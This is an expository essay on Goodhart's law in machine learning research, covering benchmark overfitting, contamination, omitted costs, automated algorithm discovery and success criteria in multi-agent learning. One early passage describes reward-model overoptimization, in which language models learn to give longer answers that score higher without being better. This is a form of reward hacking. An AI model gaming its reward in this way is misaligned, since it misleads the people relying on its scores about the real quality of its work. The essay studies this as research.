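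Extremal Goodhart occurs when score and goal are correlated in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Approximate exploitability could fail in a similar way. For ordinary policies, the winnings of an opponent trained to beat them may indicate well how exploitable they are. But if designers search through thousands of algorithms for the lowest estimate, they may select strange policies that the opponent fails to learn to beat, even though a winning reply exists.

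In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated for a reason that no longer holds once someone tries to raise the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give long answers high marks. Selecting for high marks then produces answers that are longer but no better, because length didn't cause the quality of the good answers.

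In adversarial Goodhart, a metric is exploited by someone whose aims differ from those of the people relying on it. The standard example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In algorithm research, readers want to know which method is best, while authors want theirs to look best. An author can exploit this difference by trying all the StarCraft maps and reporting the six most flattering ones. A company can do the same by privately testing many models on a leaderboard and publishing only the top one.

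Different kinds of error need different remedies. More training runs reduce regressional errors, but they would make a reward model's preference for long answers show up more reliably. Making a set of maps compulsory would reduce adversarial errors more than measuring results on each map more precisely.

### Contamination, repeated testing and omission

Three other problems can look like Goodhart's law, or overlap with it.

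Contamination means the answers to a test have got into the training data. Developers train language models on much of the public web, so this can happen without anyone trying to raise a score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. According to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

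OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. This is a separate fault, which lowers scores instead of raising them. The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably smaller, because OpenAI chose problems the model had failed.

Designers can overfit an algorithm to a test set by repeatedly adjusting it to do well on the same cases. If they settled on all their designs before seeing any results, a large test set would leave little room for overfitting. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the worry is that they use the results of earlier designs to choose the next one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates this with a simple experiment. An analyst uses the test data to decide which variables look useful, builds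 a classifier from them, and gets an accuracy that is too high when measuring it on the same data.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites a known result for the worst case in problems with two possible answers. After k tests on the same n examples, a designer can inflate the measured accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n). For 100 tests on 10,000 examples, √(k/n) is 0.1, or ten percentage points if the constant of proportionality is 1. Feldman and colleagues proved that the possible inflation is smaller when there are many possible answers, as in ImageNet.

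This kind of overfitting is a form of regressional Goodhart in which an algorithm scores well partly by luck in which test cases were chosen. Researchers can detect it by scoring the same algorithms on new test cases of the same kind. New cases won't reveal a flawed metric, because the new scores would be wrong in the same way.

Omission means the score leaves out something people care about. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 with an employee who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The two tasks are equally tiring. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task earns extra money, so the employee neglects the other one. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed wage.

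Suppose a researcher has ten weeks to make a program more accurate or cheaper to run. Suppose also that the program's usefulness equals the weeks spent on improving accuracy times the weeks spent on reducing cost. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If reviewers consider only accuracy, the researcher will spend all ten weeks on it, and usefulness falls to 10 × 0 = 0. The accuracy score may already be correct, so measuring accuracy better would not help. Reviewers would have to measure cost as well, or give accuracy less weight. This example assumes the two tasks compete for time. If a simpler design made the program both cheaper and more accurate, rewarding accuracy would help reduce cost too.

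### Winning StarCraft battles from memory

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is supposed to test whether units can fight as a team when each can see only part of the battlefield. By 2022, algorithms were winning nearly every battle in most of its 14 scenarios. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) suspected that winning didn't require much teamwork, because each scenario always began with the same units in the same positions.

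To check, they used two leading algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, to train policies that received only the current time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. Each policy had no information about where the enemies were or whether its teammates were still alive, so it could only learn which actions tended to work at each time step.

Overall, these blind policies did considerably worse than normal ones. But on at least four of the 14 maps, blind MAPPO policies did as well as those with full observations, and they still won often on several others. Blind policies failed completely on only four maps. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The error was below 10 per cent in all but two of the scenarios they tested.

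Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws new teams and starting positions at random for every battle. Blind policies could not learn to play well on any of its maps. Normal policies also struggled, and rarely won with 20 units against 23.

This is good evidence of a gap between score and goal, since a policy could win many of the old battles without reacting to anything. It is weaker evidence that the gap misdirected research, because QMIX and MAPPO, which led on the old benchmark, were also among the strongest algorithms that Ellis and colleagues tried on the new one, though with only three training runs each. A method that led on StarCraft and then did badly at other cooperative tasks would be stronger evidence of distortion.

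### Leading methods on unfamiliar tasks

In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods. They compared 11 algorithms on tasks that involve teamwork but no enemy team, such as gathering food, moving warehouse shelves and making soup. They trained each algorithm five times and averaged the rewards of the best policy from each run.

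Four of the algorithms, MASER, EMC, CDS and EOI, had achieved leading results on StarCraft, simulated football or both. Each takes an older algorithm and adds rewards that encourage agents to explore, so the older algorithm is a natural comparison. The table shows one task from each of three benchmarks. Higher numbers are better, which in the last column means closer to zero.

| Algorithm | Gathering food (two players) | Making soup (small kitchen) | Opening doors with pressure plates (four players) |
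|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.89 | 0 | −211 |
| MASER, built on QMIX | 0.01 | 0 | −88 |
| QPLEX | 0.98 | 87 | −652 |
| EMC, built on QPLEX | 0.87 | 0 | −4,518 |
| CDS, built on QPLEX | 0.91 | 187 | −1,926 |
| MAA2C | 0.81 | 287 | −282 |
| EOI, built on MAA2C | 0.34 | 280 | −3,051 |

Some of these averages are very uncertain. QPLEX's soup score, for instance, is 87 plus or minus 123. But across most of the benchmarks, MASER, EMC and EOI did clearly worse than the standard algorithms. CDS was the exception and ranked among the best at moving shelves.

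Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest why the additions backfired. MASER and EMC use their own estimates of future reward to decide where to explore. When agents rarely receive a reward, those estimates are nearly meaningless and lead the agents to pursue irrelevant subgoals. EOI encourages each agent to behave differently from its teammates, which can hinder them when they all need to act together.

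These results fit the idea that researchers kept additions that helped on a few popular benchmarks and mistook them for general improvements. There are two reasons for caution. First, Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended in the original papers and did little tuning for the new tasks, so some methods might have done better with other settings, although preliminary trials suggested that tuning made no significant difference. Second, QPLEX was among the most consistent algorithms on the new tasks even though it was originally evaluated only on StarCraft, so evidently a method developed on a narrow benchmark can still work more broadly.

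The study also reports training times, which papers in this field often leave out. On the three warehouse tasks, EMC took an average of 19 days to train, compared with nine hours for MAA2C, yet EMC earned lower rewards on every task.

### Accuracy at any price

Omitting cost has had similar effects on AI agents, here meaning programs that call a language model repeatedly to complete a task. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems whose leaderboard ranked entries by accuracy. Several leading agents had elaborate designs. Reflexion has the model reflect on why its last answer failed, LDB has it debug the code, and LATS explores many alternative solutions.

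Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with much simpler ones. "Retry" asks the same model again, up to five times, if its code fails the problem's example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the answers a little more random each time. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. They ran every agent five times on the full benchmark.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 per cent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The papers that introduced these agents had not reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of none that had compared its agent with any of the three simple strategies on HumanEval. Researchers had therefore credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from making more attempts. An earlier system, AlphaCode,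 solved almost none of its programming problems with one attempt, over 15 per cent with 1,000, and over 30 per cent with a million.

Kapoor and colleagues then optimized designs for both cost and accuracy on a question-answering benchmark. They cut the cost of each use by 53 per cent with one language model and 41 per cent with another, at similar accuracy. This supports the multitask explanation, since large savings were available once researchers looked for them.

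The comparison shows that ranking agents by accuracy did not penalise waste, but it doesn't show how many designers would have built something simpler under a different ranking. It also covers only three elaborate agents and one fairly easy benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may be worth the money on harder problems.

### Years of reuse with little overfitting

If researchers overfit whenever they reuse a test, image classification should be full of examples. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, retested models on new photographs not only for ImageNet but also for a smaller benchmark called CIFAR-10. Researchers had been using both for about a decade. The new test sets held 10,000 and 2,000 photographs, and accuracy fell on both. They divide the fall into three parts:

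fall in accuracy = overfitting to the old photographs + difference in difficulty + sampling luck

Sampling luck could account for only about one percentage point in either direction. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same photographs, so if overfitting were the cause, their accuracy should have fallen the most, but it fell the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6 to 73.1. Each percentage point gained on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

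The new photographs were probably just harder. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues paid workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. On a test set of the photographs that the most workers picked, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. On a test set that matched the original's mix of easy and hard photographs as closely as they could, it was 12 points lower. They can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, but that would leave the ranking intact.

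*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoided the problem of difficulty by using 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set in two, usually at random. During the contest, entrants see only their scores on the public part, and scores on the private part decide the winner. An entry that overfits should therefore score higher on the public part than on the private one.

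The differences were typically below one percentage point, even among the top entries and in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Most of the exceptions had an obvious flaw. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples that came from the brains of just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples.

This is strong evidence against the idea that reusing a test soon makes it worthless. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may learn too little from each test to overfit badly, or that the models they try may be too similar. But both studies kept the original metric, so they couldn't have detected a problem like the missing costs on HumanEval.

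### Why fixed games may be different

Image benchmarks have thousands of separate test cases, while the original StarCraft benchmark had 14. Researchers can play 10,000 battles on one map to get a precise win rate, but that rate is weak evidence of performance on other maps. The Kaggle contest had the same weakness because its thousands of recordings came from only seven people. If a designer tries 14 variants on 14 independent cases, √(k/n) already reaches 1 and the formula gives no protection. The formula applies to classifiers and is only an analogy for games, but it suggests why results from small sets of games deserve more suspicion.

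Image models also never train on the test photographs, whereas StarCraft policies train on the same maps and against the same built-in opponent they face in the test, so a memorised sequence of actions could win. At rock-paper-scissors, IMPALA won far less against programs held out of training than against those it had trained with, which suggests how much this overlap can matter.

Designers can also write knowledge of the test into the program. Kapoor and colleagues describe an agent called STeP, which led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. This was a sensible choice for developers who had set out to handle tasks they knew in advance, but STeP's score of 35.8 per cent is a poor guide to how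 it would do on other websites. Of the 33 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, 17 had no held-out tests and no stated plan to add any.

Game researchers may also learn more from each test than Kaggle entrants do. An entrant receives one number per submission, while a researcher can watch a battle, notice where the team goes wrong, and change the algorithm to fix that mistake. Programs that search for algorithms automatically can try far more variants than a person, which gives them more chances to over-specialise.

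This evidence doesn't show whether the StarCraft rankings were wrong, because SMACv2 changed the skills that a team needs as well as the maps. A closer equivalent of the ImageNet study would be to design 14 new fixed maps in the same way as the originals, retrain the same algorithms on them, and compare the rankings.

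## Evidence from automated algorithm search

Automated search is a cleaner test of how metrics and benchmarks shape algorithms than the history of chess or deep learning, because researchers can change the score or the test games and keep everything else the same. They define the score before the search begins, and the program keeps the candidates that score well, whether or not anyone finds them elegant.

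An automated search selects algorithms by their scores alone, so the first step of the four-step argument is true by design. The results can show how much the winning algorithm depends on the evaluation under this kind of selection, but they can't show that human researchers behave the same way.

### Rewriting code to lower exploitability

Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs. It starts with a known algorithm and repeats four steps:

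1. Choose a program from the collection so far, favouring those with high scores.
2. Ask a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve it by changing a few lines.
3. Run the new program on the training games and compute its score.
4. Add it to the collection if the code works.

The score, or fitness, of an algorithm A is its exploitability with a minus sign, averaged over the four training games:

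Fitness(A) = −(1/4) × Σ Exploitability(A, g), summed over the games g

Exploitability(A, g) is the exploitability of the policies A produces in game g after a fixed number of iterations. A perfect score is 0.

This average favors improvements in games where exploitability is still high. Cutting exploitability from 0.1 to 0.05 in one game raises fitness by 0.0125, while cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001 in another, a tenfold improvement, raises fitness by only about 0.0002. AlphaEvolve partly offsets this by sometimes using the score on a single game to choose which program to edit, but Li and colleagues used the average to choose which algorithms to report.

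The training games are small bluffing or bidding games: Kuhn poker with three players, Leduc poker with two, Goofspiel with four cards, and liar's dice with five-sided dice. The fourteen test games include a larger version of each, and other games such as Battleship.

### Learning from regret

Li and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to two families of algorithms. One is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which players compete against each other many times and track how much better they would have done with other actions.

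Suppose you play paper in rock-paper-scissors and your opponent plays scissors, so you lose 1 point. Rock would have won 1 point, which gives it a regret of 2, and scissors would have drawn, which gives it a regret of 1. CFR adds up these regrets and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. After this one round, you would play rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third.

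In a card game, CFR keeps separate totals for each situation a player can recognise, such as holding a king after the opponent has bet. The policy from any one iteration may be far from an equilibrium, so CFR returns an average of the policies from many iterations.

A designer has to decide how quickly to discount old regrets, how to turn regrets into probabilities, and how much weight to give each iteration in the average. Researchers have published hand-designed variants that differ in these choices. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the code for all three, starting from the variant CFR+.

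The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR). It discounts old regrets more heavily when recent ones are large, increases new positive regrets by 10 per cent, and leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy. VAD-CFR matched or beat the best earlier methods in 10 of the 11 games tested.

A person would probably have designed a simpler algorithm than VAD-CFR. One factor in its policy-averaging formula gives more weight to iterations with large regrets, while another gives them less. AlphaEvolve's search created little pressure to remove such complications as long as the score stayed high, although about a fifth of its requests to the language model asked for simpler code.

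### What helped only on the training games

Li and colleagues removed parts of VAD-CFR to find out which ones mattered, scoring each result separately on the training games and the test games. Without volatility tracking, VAD-CFR scored −0.842 on the training games and −0.029 on the test games. WOP-CFR, a simplified algorithm, scored −0.802 and +0.119.

These scores seem to be changes relative to the full VAD-CFR, which would itself score 0, with negative numbers meaning worse results. If so, volatility tracking helped a lot on the four training games, which AlphaEvolve had used, but hardly at all on the fourteen test games. WOP-CFR was much worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but slightly better on the test games.

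This suggests that the choice of training games affected the design. If AlphaEvolve had searched with the fourteen test games instead, it would have been less likely to keep volatility tracking. But with only four training games, a large effect in one can dominate the training score.

The test score for WOP-CFR is also probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues used test scores to help decide which parts of the algorithm to keep, so the test games were no longer truly held out. A fair test would need new games.

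Nobody would have noticed the difference without the held-out games. *DiscoGen* (2026), which describes a system that generates algorithm-discovery tasks, also reports results on training and test tasks separately.

An early trial used two-player instead of three-player Kuhn poker, and liar's dice with four-sided instead of five-sided dice. It produced AOD-CFR, which discounts old regrets on a fixed schedule instead of in response to volatility, and starts averaging at the first iteration. This hints that the choice of training games affects which algorithm a search produces. However, two searches with identical games might also have ended with different algorithms. With only one reported search for each set of games, we can't separate the effect of the games from chance.

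### Why wait 500 iterations?

Li and colleagues measured exploitability at iteration 1,000, so a useless average policy early in the run did not hurt an algorithm's score. VAD-CFR starts its average at iteration 500, and anyone who stopped it at iteration 400 would have no average policy to use.

The scoring rule may have produced the delay, but Li and colleagues don't establish this. They note that the language model proposed 500 without information about when scoring would take place. Selection could still have favoured 500, because a delay of 1,200 would have scored terribly and been dropped. But leaving out early iterations might help under many scoring rules, since early policies tend to be poor. Li and colleagues explain the delay as a way to keep early noise out of the result. Rerunning the search with exploitability measured at iteration 200, or averaged over the whole run, would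 help settle the question.

Numerical computing provides clearer evidence of this kind of dependence. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes a search for algorithms that fit equations to data, which rewarded speed at reaching an accuracy of 10⁻⁴. The winning algorithm stayed faster than all its rivals on problems of other sizes and levels of numerical difficulty, and it also met looser accuracy targets, but it failed to reach a stricter accuracy of 10⁻⁶.

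### Building a population of policies

The other family of algorithms in Li and colleagues' work is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which solves a game by building a collection of policies. At each iteration, it chooses a mix of those policies, finds the best reply to that mix, and adds the reply to the collection.

The choice of mix can determine whether the collection gains a new strategy. Suppose the collection for rock-paper-scissors contains "always rock" and "always paper". The best reply to an equal mix of the two is paper, which the collection already has. The best reply to paper alone is scissors, and adding it allows an equal mix of all three, which is the Nash equilibrium.

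AlphaEvolve rewrote the code that chooses the mix of policies for training and the code that chooses the final mix for measuring exploitability. The resulting algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, blends a cautious, regret-based method with one that favours the policies currently earning the most. The second method's share falls from 30 to 5 per cent over the first 75 iterations, and Li and colleagues measured exploitability at iteration 100. SHOR-PSRO matched or beat the best earlier methods on 8 of the 11 games in the sweep.

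Several of the test games are larger versions of the training games, so good results on them could reflect structure the two sets share. Li and colleagues therefore generated games with random payoffs, in which one player's gains are the others' losses. These games had three to five players with 20 to 100 actions each, and the researchers generated 1,000 games for every combination of player and action counts they tried. SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO, another new algorithm from the same family, ended with lower exploitability than all the established methods in every combination.

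The results on the random games are good evidence that the search found something general, because those games share no cards, dice or betting with the training games. But the metric was still exploitability, and the results don't show how these algorithms would do by another standard, such as winnings against weak opponents, or in games where players can gain by cooperating.

### Changing the task or the metric

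A more direct test of steering is to keep the search method the same and change what it optimises for. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of search separately on 17 tasks, including simulated robot walking, pushing objects with a robot arm, and driving. Every search started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

When Li, Ge and colleagues took the best algorithm for each task, 16 of the 17 algorithms shared one change to SAC. SAC learns to predict future rewards and penalises the square of its errors, so a few very large errors can dominate its learning. The 16 algorithms instead used a formula that limits the influence of large errors. Researchers would probably have found this improvement with almost any of the 17 tasks as their benchmark.

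Other changes depended on the task. SAC makes two predictions of future reward and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating it. During training, many winning algorithms changed how conservative their estimates were. Those for walking and running tasks started with more optimistic estimates and made them more conservative, while those for robot-arm and driving tasks made theirs less conservative.

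Some winners were too closely tied to their own task. Li, Ge and colleagues tested four winners on eight other walking and running tasks each. Three improved results on six or seven of the eight tasks, but the fourth improved results on only two. Its code changed behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps that had suited the original task.

The testing procedure can also affect which algorithms a search finds. To save computing power, Li, Ge and colleagues trained most candidates for only 50,000 steps and reserved the full million for a few finalists. They acknowledge that this can eliminate algorithms that start slowly but would have ended up ahead. Human researchers may make the same mistake when they abandon an idea after poor early results.

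*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) changed the metric instead. Language models wrote code for the players in Cleanup, a game in which players collect apples that grow only if someone spends time cleaning a shared river. The metric was the players' total payoff in some searches and the worst-off player's payoff in others.

When the metric was total payoff, a typical program made the same players clean all the time, which produced plenty of apples but left the cleaners badly off. None of the searches using this metric produced an explicit fairness mechanism. When the metric was the worst-off player's payoff, three of four searches produced programs that rotated the cleaning duty in turns of about 50 steps. The fourth produced a program with a synchronised schedule of cleaning and collecting.

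In the programs written by Gemini, rotation made payoffs fairer and reduced the total by at most 1 per cent, but the searches produced fair programs only when the metric rewarded fairness. This is a very simple form of the multitask problem, since a search can miss an unmeasured improvement even when that improvement would barely reduce the measured score.

These searches come closest to testing the whole argument, and their results changed in the direction it predicts. However, they involved only a few runs in two games, and the models wrote policies for those games instead of general learning algorithms. They therefore don't establish that a metric can have as clear an effect on an algorithm that must learn many different games.

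### From 57 games to 103

If a search over-specialises in its training games, an obvious remedy is to use more games and more varied ones. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) tried this with DiscoRL, a method for discovering reinforcement learning algorithms.

DiscoRL searches for a learning rule by adjusting a neural network rather than editing code. This network, which starts out random, determines how other networks update their policies and predictions. Many agents use the same rule at once, each in its own game, and DiscoRL adjusts the rule in the direction that would have increased their reward. Researchers then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents in games that weren't part of the search.

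Oh and colleagues first discovered a rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games, and then another, Disco103, on 103 environments that also included two harder collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They tested both rules on three games they had not used for discovery: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon adventure; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They report that DiscoRL improved as they increased the number, variety and complexity of the training environments.

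This result supports the idea that broader evaluation leads to more general algorithms. It doesn't show how much variety itself contributed, because Oh and colleagues also credit the total amount of experience. A rule trained on 103 environments may be better because it was trained on more experience, or because the added games are harder. The games are also single-player, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule would deal with unfamiliar opponents.

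Generating games automatically would be an easier way to add variety. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) used DiscoRL's method but replaced the human-made training games with 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard algorithm could learn to beat very simple strategies, such as repeating one action.

The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games that Gaspard tried. These were the 16 training games, four other generated games, and six human-made ones, including Space Invaders and a simulated moon landing. Training on random games can therefore improve a rule. But DQN, a well-known algorithm from the 2010s, did better than the trained rule on 25 of the 26.

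The comparison with Disco103, DiscoRL's released rule, is more informative about steering. GREMLIN scored higher on nine of its 16 training games, but Disco103 scored higher on five of the six human-made games. Each rule tended to do better on the kind of game it had trained on, though GREMLIN's lead on its own games was narrow.

GREMLIN's results also varied between agents. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard ran the discovery process only once.

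The limited variety of the generated games may explain why GREMLIN fell short. Every game lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, so agents had little practice at pursuing distant goals. But the rule also trained on far less experience, about 225 million steps compared with some 34 billion for Disco57. To separate these explanations, Gaspard suggests running two searches with the same total number of steps, one on a fixed set of games and the other on a steady supply of new games of the same kind. If the second search found a better rule, variety would be the likely cause.

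### Theory and curiosity

Automated searches probably overstate how strongly an evaluation influences human research. People may keep working on an idea that scores badly because they have theoretical grounds to expect it to work, or because they are curious. Some researchers kept working on neural networks long before AlexNet's victory, whereas a program that favours the highest scores would have had nothing similar to make it keep a weak method for so long.

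Searches that use language models still draw on human theory, because the models have learned from published research. Some of Li and colleagues' prompts also asked Gemini for ideas inspired by game theory, economics and other fields. The search keeps programs based on their scores, but the model's training and prompts influence which programs it proposes.

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a case where such knowledge seems to have protected against over-specialisation. They looked for a replacement for one part of PPO, a popular human-designed reinforcement learning algorithm. This part limits how much a policy can change in a single update. In some searches, a language model proposed formulas to replace it, while in others an evolutionary method adjusted a neural network to replace it.

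The language model's formulas did significantly worse than the neural networks on the training tasks but best on unfamiliar ones, so selecting by training score alone would have rejected the formulas that worked best elsewhere. Goldie and colleagues think the formulas did this because they stayed close to PPO, which already worked on a wide range of problems. The comparison was not entirely even, because the formulas used settings tuned separately for each task. Goldie and colleagues also ran each search only once. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, failed badly when they asked it to design a more complicated component with many inputs, although newer models might do better.

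## What counts as success when several agents learn at once

In the Cleanup searches, programs that shared the cleaning fairly appeared only when the metric was the worst-off player's payoff. Some human researchers have also designed algorithms specifically to meet one definition of success. A single agent's goal is usually to earn as much reward as possible over time, but Du and colleagues note that the goals of multi-agent learning are sometimes less clearly defined. Researchers have proposed several since the 1990s.

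### Algorithms built around equilibrium

Many early methods extended Q-learning, a standard algorithm for single agents. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward it will earn if it takes action a in state s. After taking the action, receiving reward r and arriving in a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × V(s′)]

Here α sets how far the estimate moves, γ gives later rewards less weight, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the new state. A single agent can set V(s′) to its highest estimate in that state, because it can choose the best action there. This doesn't work with other players, because the reward also depends on what they do.

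*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) traces a series of algorithms that all estimate Q for every combination of the players' actions and differ mainly in how they calculate V.

| Algorithm | Value of the new state |
|---|---|
| Minimax-Q (1994) | The most the player can guarantee against any opponent |
| Nash-Q (1998) | The player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game that the estimates define |
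| Friend-or-Foe Q (2001) | The highest payoff if the other player is a friend, the guaranteed payoff if a foe |
| CE-Q (2002) | The player's payoff in a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal such as a traffic light |

Researchers judged these algorithms mainly by whether they converged to an equilibrium in self-play. Minimax-Q provably does so in zero-sum games. The proof for Nash-Q covers only games that closely resemble zero-sum or purely cooperative ones. The estimated game must also meet this condition at every step of learning, which is hard to check in advance.

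In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso (2001) turned this standard into two explicit criteria. Both refer to stationary policies, which choose actions with the same probabilities regardless of what happened before.

- **Rationality:** if the other players settle on stationary policies, the learner settles on a stationary policy that is a best reply to them.
- **Convergence:** the learner always settles on a stationary policy.

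If two copies of an algorithm meet both criteria in self-play, each ends up playing a best reply to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Bowling and Veloso found that existing algorithms failed one criterion or the other, so they designed a new one called WoLF, short for "Win or Learn Fast". It changes its policy quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners that always adjust at the same speed can keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back. Slowing down while ahead gives the other player time to adapt, and the cycles can shrink towards the equilibrium. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2006) explains that one version decides whether it is winning by comparing its payoff with that of a Nash equilibrium.

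The 2001 paper proved that the algorithm was rational and showed in experiments that it converged. A longer article, *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), proved convergence in self-play for a restricted class of games.

Bowling and Veloso published their criteria and algorithm together, so they might have chosen criteria to suit an algorithm they already had in mind. Powers and Shoham report in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that Conitzer and Sandholm later adopted the same two criteria and built an algorithm, AWESOME, that meets them in all repeated games. The title of the AWESOME paper names both properties. Conitzer and Sandholm used criteria that others had already published, so in this case the definition of success clearly influenced what they built.

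### Four problems under one name

Shoham, Powers and Grenager thought the field was using Nash equilibrium both as a component of algorithms like Nash-Q and as the test of whether those algorithms worked, and they objected for several reasons. An equilibrium is a point where learning could stop, but it doesn't specify what a player should do before then. Many games also have more than one equilibrium, so two players may aim for different ones unless something outside the game coordinates them. And the equilibria in question were for a single round, while the players would meet repeatedly.

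The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the last objection matters. In Powers and Shoham's version, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. Mutual defection is again the only equilibrium of a single round. But tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, earns 3 per round when it plays itself. It would fail a test that required the one-round equilibrium, even though it earns three times as much as mutual defection.

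Requiring a stationary policy can also rule out good behaviour. In the game of Chicken, each player dares or yields:

| | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In the game of Chicken, players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. If both instead use the same stationary policy, they average at most about 2.1 each, because they sometimes both dare or both yield. A learner that discovers turn-taking never converges in Bowling and Veloso's sense, which requires it to settle on a stationary policy.

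Shoham, Powers and Grenager blamed these difficulties on the lack of a clear problem. They asked what question Nash-Q answered, and separated four problems that researchers might be trying to solve.

| Problem | Question | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How do people learn when others are learning too? | A model that matches people's behaviour in experiments |
| Distributed AI | How should one designer program many agents? | Agents that together reach the best joint policy |
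| Equilibrium | Which learning algorithms are best replies to each other? | No player gains by switching to another algorithm |
| AI | What is the best learning algorithm for one agent, given the kinds of agents it will meet? | High reward against those agents |

An algorithm can work well for one purpose and be useless for another. A designer who controls every robot in a warehouse doesn't need to worry that one robot could gain by deviating, since no robot is free to deviate. A psychologist's model of human learning may be accurate because it makes the same mistakes people do.

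They thought the fourth problem suited AI best, and pointed to the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs bid against one another in several markets. The teams thought about how their rivals might behave, but none of their programs computed a Nash equilibrium. The programs mostly predicted prices and treated them as outside events. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) again urged researchers to keep the agendas separate.

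### Three requirements and an algorithm to match

In 2004 Powers and Shoham proposed criteria based on the payoff an agent earns instead of whether its policy converges. The designer chooses a target class of opponents, and the criteria set a minimum average payoff in each of three situations.

| Requirement | Opponent | Minimum average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of the chosen class | V_BR − ε |
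| Compatibility | A copy of the algorithm | V_selfPlay − ε |
| Safety | Anyone | V_security − ε |

V_BR is the expected average payoff of a best reply to the actual opponent. V_selfPlay is the lowest payoff the player gets in any Nash equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal when compared only with the other equilibria. V_security is the maximin payoff, the most the player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent:

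V_security = max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of EV(π₁, π₂) ]

EV(π₁, π₂) is the player's expected payoff from strategy π₁ when the opponent uses π₂.

The algorithm also has to reach these payoffs reasonably quickly, whereas Bowling and Veloso's criteria set no time limit. For any ε and δ above zero, there must be a number of rounds T₀ after which the algorithm meets each minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. T₀ must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes in the game and the largest difference between payoffs, so it cannot grow exponentially.

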